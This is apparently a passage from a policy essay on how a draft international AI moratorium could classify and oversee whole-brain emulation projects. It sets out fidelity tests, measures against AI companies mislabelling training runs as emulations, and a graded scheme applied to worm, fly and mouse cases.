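Agreement will be difficult for reasons that *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* sets out. Modellers must choose many settings at once, and organisations with different priorities will make different trade-offs, so a single measure of fidelity is hard to define. A regulator could avoid a single score by setting a few minimum tests:

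- The laboratory documents which animals the wiring came from and which parts it had to guess.
- The model predicts recordings of brain activity that the team did not use to fit it.
- It predicts what happens in living animals when experimenters silence chosen neurons.
- Its performance falls when an inspector scrambles the wiring.

Passing these tests would show that the system really is an emulation, but it shouldn't move the project to a lower grade of oversight. A more faithful mouse emulation is more predictable, though it is also more likely to suffer and to contain a learning rule worth copying.

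### AI projects labelled as emulations

The draft's current rules depend on what a computation does, so the owner of an AI project gains nothing by calling it an emulation. An exemption for emulations would give owners a reason to use that label.

Even honest projects can be hard to classify. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a proposal called "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads". The team would record extensive video and sound throughout a mouse's life, use deep learning to build a virtual twin, and then scan the mouse's wiring to check that the two were equivalent. They estimated the cost at about $10 million and hoped to succeed without a full understanding of neuroscience. The twin would be a trained simulation, at least until the scan showed that it was equivalent to the mouse. An AI company could propose something similar with a much larger network and training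 data that had little to do with mice.

Drafters could remove most of the advantage by exempting particular computations rather than whole projects. Running wiring copied from a brain would be exempt, but every operation used for training would still count towards the usual limits. If the emulated animal learned, the laboratory would need a specific exemption.

Inspectors should also look at the training data. A mouse project needs neural recordings and videos of mice, but has no obvious use for millions of books or computer programs. The draft already gives officials access to all training data and code above the monitored threshold. Comparing the sizes of the copied and engineered parts would also help.

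None of this would catch a company that ran a genuine emulation during the day and trained an unrelated AI on the same chips at night. Repeat runs and power measurements might expose it. An employee might also report it, since Scher and colleagues propose protecting people who report false declarations and voiding contracts that forbid such reports. A company that lied about an emulation should lose the exemption for all its projects.

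Too much suspicion would also do harm, by delaying useful research. Another group at the Foresight Institute workshop proposed deleting information from artificial neural networks and then trying to restore their abilities, to learn how much detail a brain scan must capture. This is machine-learning research with a legitimate use in emulation, and projects like it shouldn't have to wait a year for a ruling. If the research division hasn't answered within, say, 30 days, a laboratory working below the monitored threshold should be free to start.

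### Five rulings

The scheme below grades emulations mainly by size and plasticity. Trained parts remain subject to the draft's ordinary limits in every grade, and rules to protect the animals would apply separately.

| Grade | Projects | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Stored wiring maps of any size; models with fewer than a million neurons, including those that learn | None under the moratorium |
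| Registered | Larger models without long-term plasticity | A yearly declaration, and notice before adding plasticity, a physical body or outside network access |
| Licensed | Larger models with any of those additions | Approval in advance, inspections, tests of ability and an ethics review |
| Prohibited | Enlarging a mammal emulation beyond the size of the animal's brain, or retraining it for general intellectual work | No work without an exception that both the United States and China accept |

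**OpenWorm** belongs in the open grade because its 302 neurons are far below the million-neuron floor. It should stay there if the project adds senses, neuropeptides and learning, because even a perfect emulation would have only a worm's abilities. Registration would take its volunteers little time, but it would add little because officials can already read the project's public code.

**Eon's fly** is also open, even though its walking controllers are ordinary AI. Training them would have used far less computing than the monitored threshold, and the brain model is well below the million-neuron floor. The fly doesn't need an exemption for emulations, so the dispute over the word "upload" doesn't matter here. Eon's next project is more important. The Decoder reported that the company plans to emulate a 70-million-neuron mouse brain within two years, well ahead of the 2030s date that Schons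 considers optimistic. Eon should register that project once it starts assembling the model, even if the schedule slips.

**A learning fly model that steers a real drone** would set off several triggers because it learns, has a physical body, does something no fly does, and would probably depend on a trained interface. No published system appears to combine all of these. It should still be in the open grade, rather than a grade set by adding up triggers, because a fly's simple learning offers AI developers nothing new and a conventional controller could fly the same drone.

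The drone could still hit someone or carry a weapon, so it should face the same aviation and weapons rules as any other autonomous drone. Because the model learns, the operator should either freeze the model's connections before flying near people or restore a tested version before each flight. A walking machine can cut its motors when commands stop arriving, but a drone would fall, so it also needs a separate safety controller.

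**The mouse cortex simulation on a supercomputer** should go on the register because of what researchers might add to it later. It has well over a million neurons but no body and no evident ability to do anything. Inspectors would already be at the site, since every supercomputer is a covered cluster. They should rely on declarations and repeat runs and leave the fast links between chips alone.

If the team switched on long-term plasticity, the project would need a licence. But the learning rules might be crude placeholders that produce no learning in the cortex. In that case, inspectors could run the before-and-after test and return the project to the register within weeks. Without this option, modellers would face months of review for adding a few lines of standard code.

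**A whole mouse emulation that learns in a simulated body** is the hardest case. It should need a licence, with these conditions:

- US and Chinese inspectors approve the start of learning in writing, and a carveout lets the mouse continue past the draft's training limits.
- Auditors work inside the laboratory and repeat the tests of ability at regular intervals.
- The mouse has no physical body or outside network access until it has passed those tests.
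- The licence caps animal-years per year, and copies may not combine what they learn.
- An ethics committee reviews painful experiments as it would for living mice.
- The research division reviews any new learning rule before the laboratory publishes it.

The draft could support most of this, but Controlled status would require a finding that the work materially advances superintelligence or undermines verification. That finding would be hard to justify for a mouse emulation that merely behaves like a mouse, but reasonable for a discovery that let AI developers train general models with far less computing. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by adding large learning emulations of mammals to the Controlled list by name.

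Registering mouse emulations would be too weak on its own, because another team might enlarge the emulated cortex or copy its way of learning before officials could react. A ban is easier to defend. Someone who mainly wants to delay advanced AI could ban mouse emulations that learn but allow ones with frozen connections, which would still be useful for studying perception.

A licence is better as long as ordinary research on plasticity remains legal, because that research could reveal the same learning rules without an audit. But a licensed project might find those rules first. If its results reached AI developers despite the review, officials should suspend the licence and allow only the frozen version.
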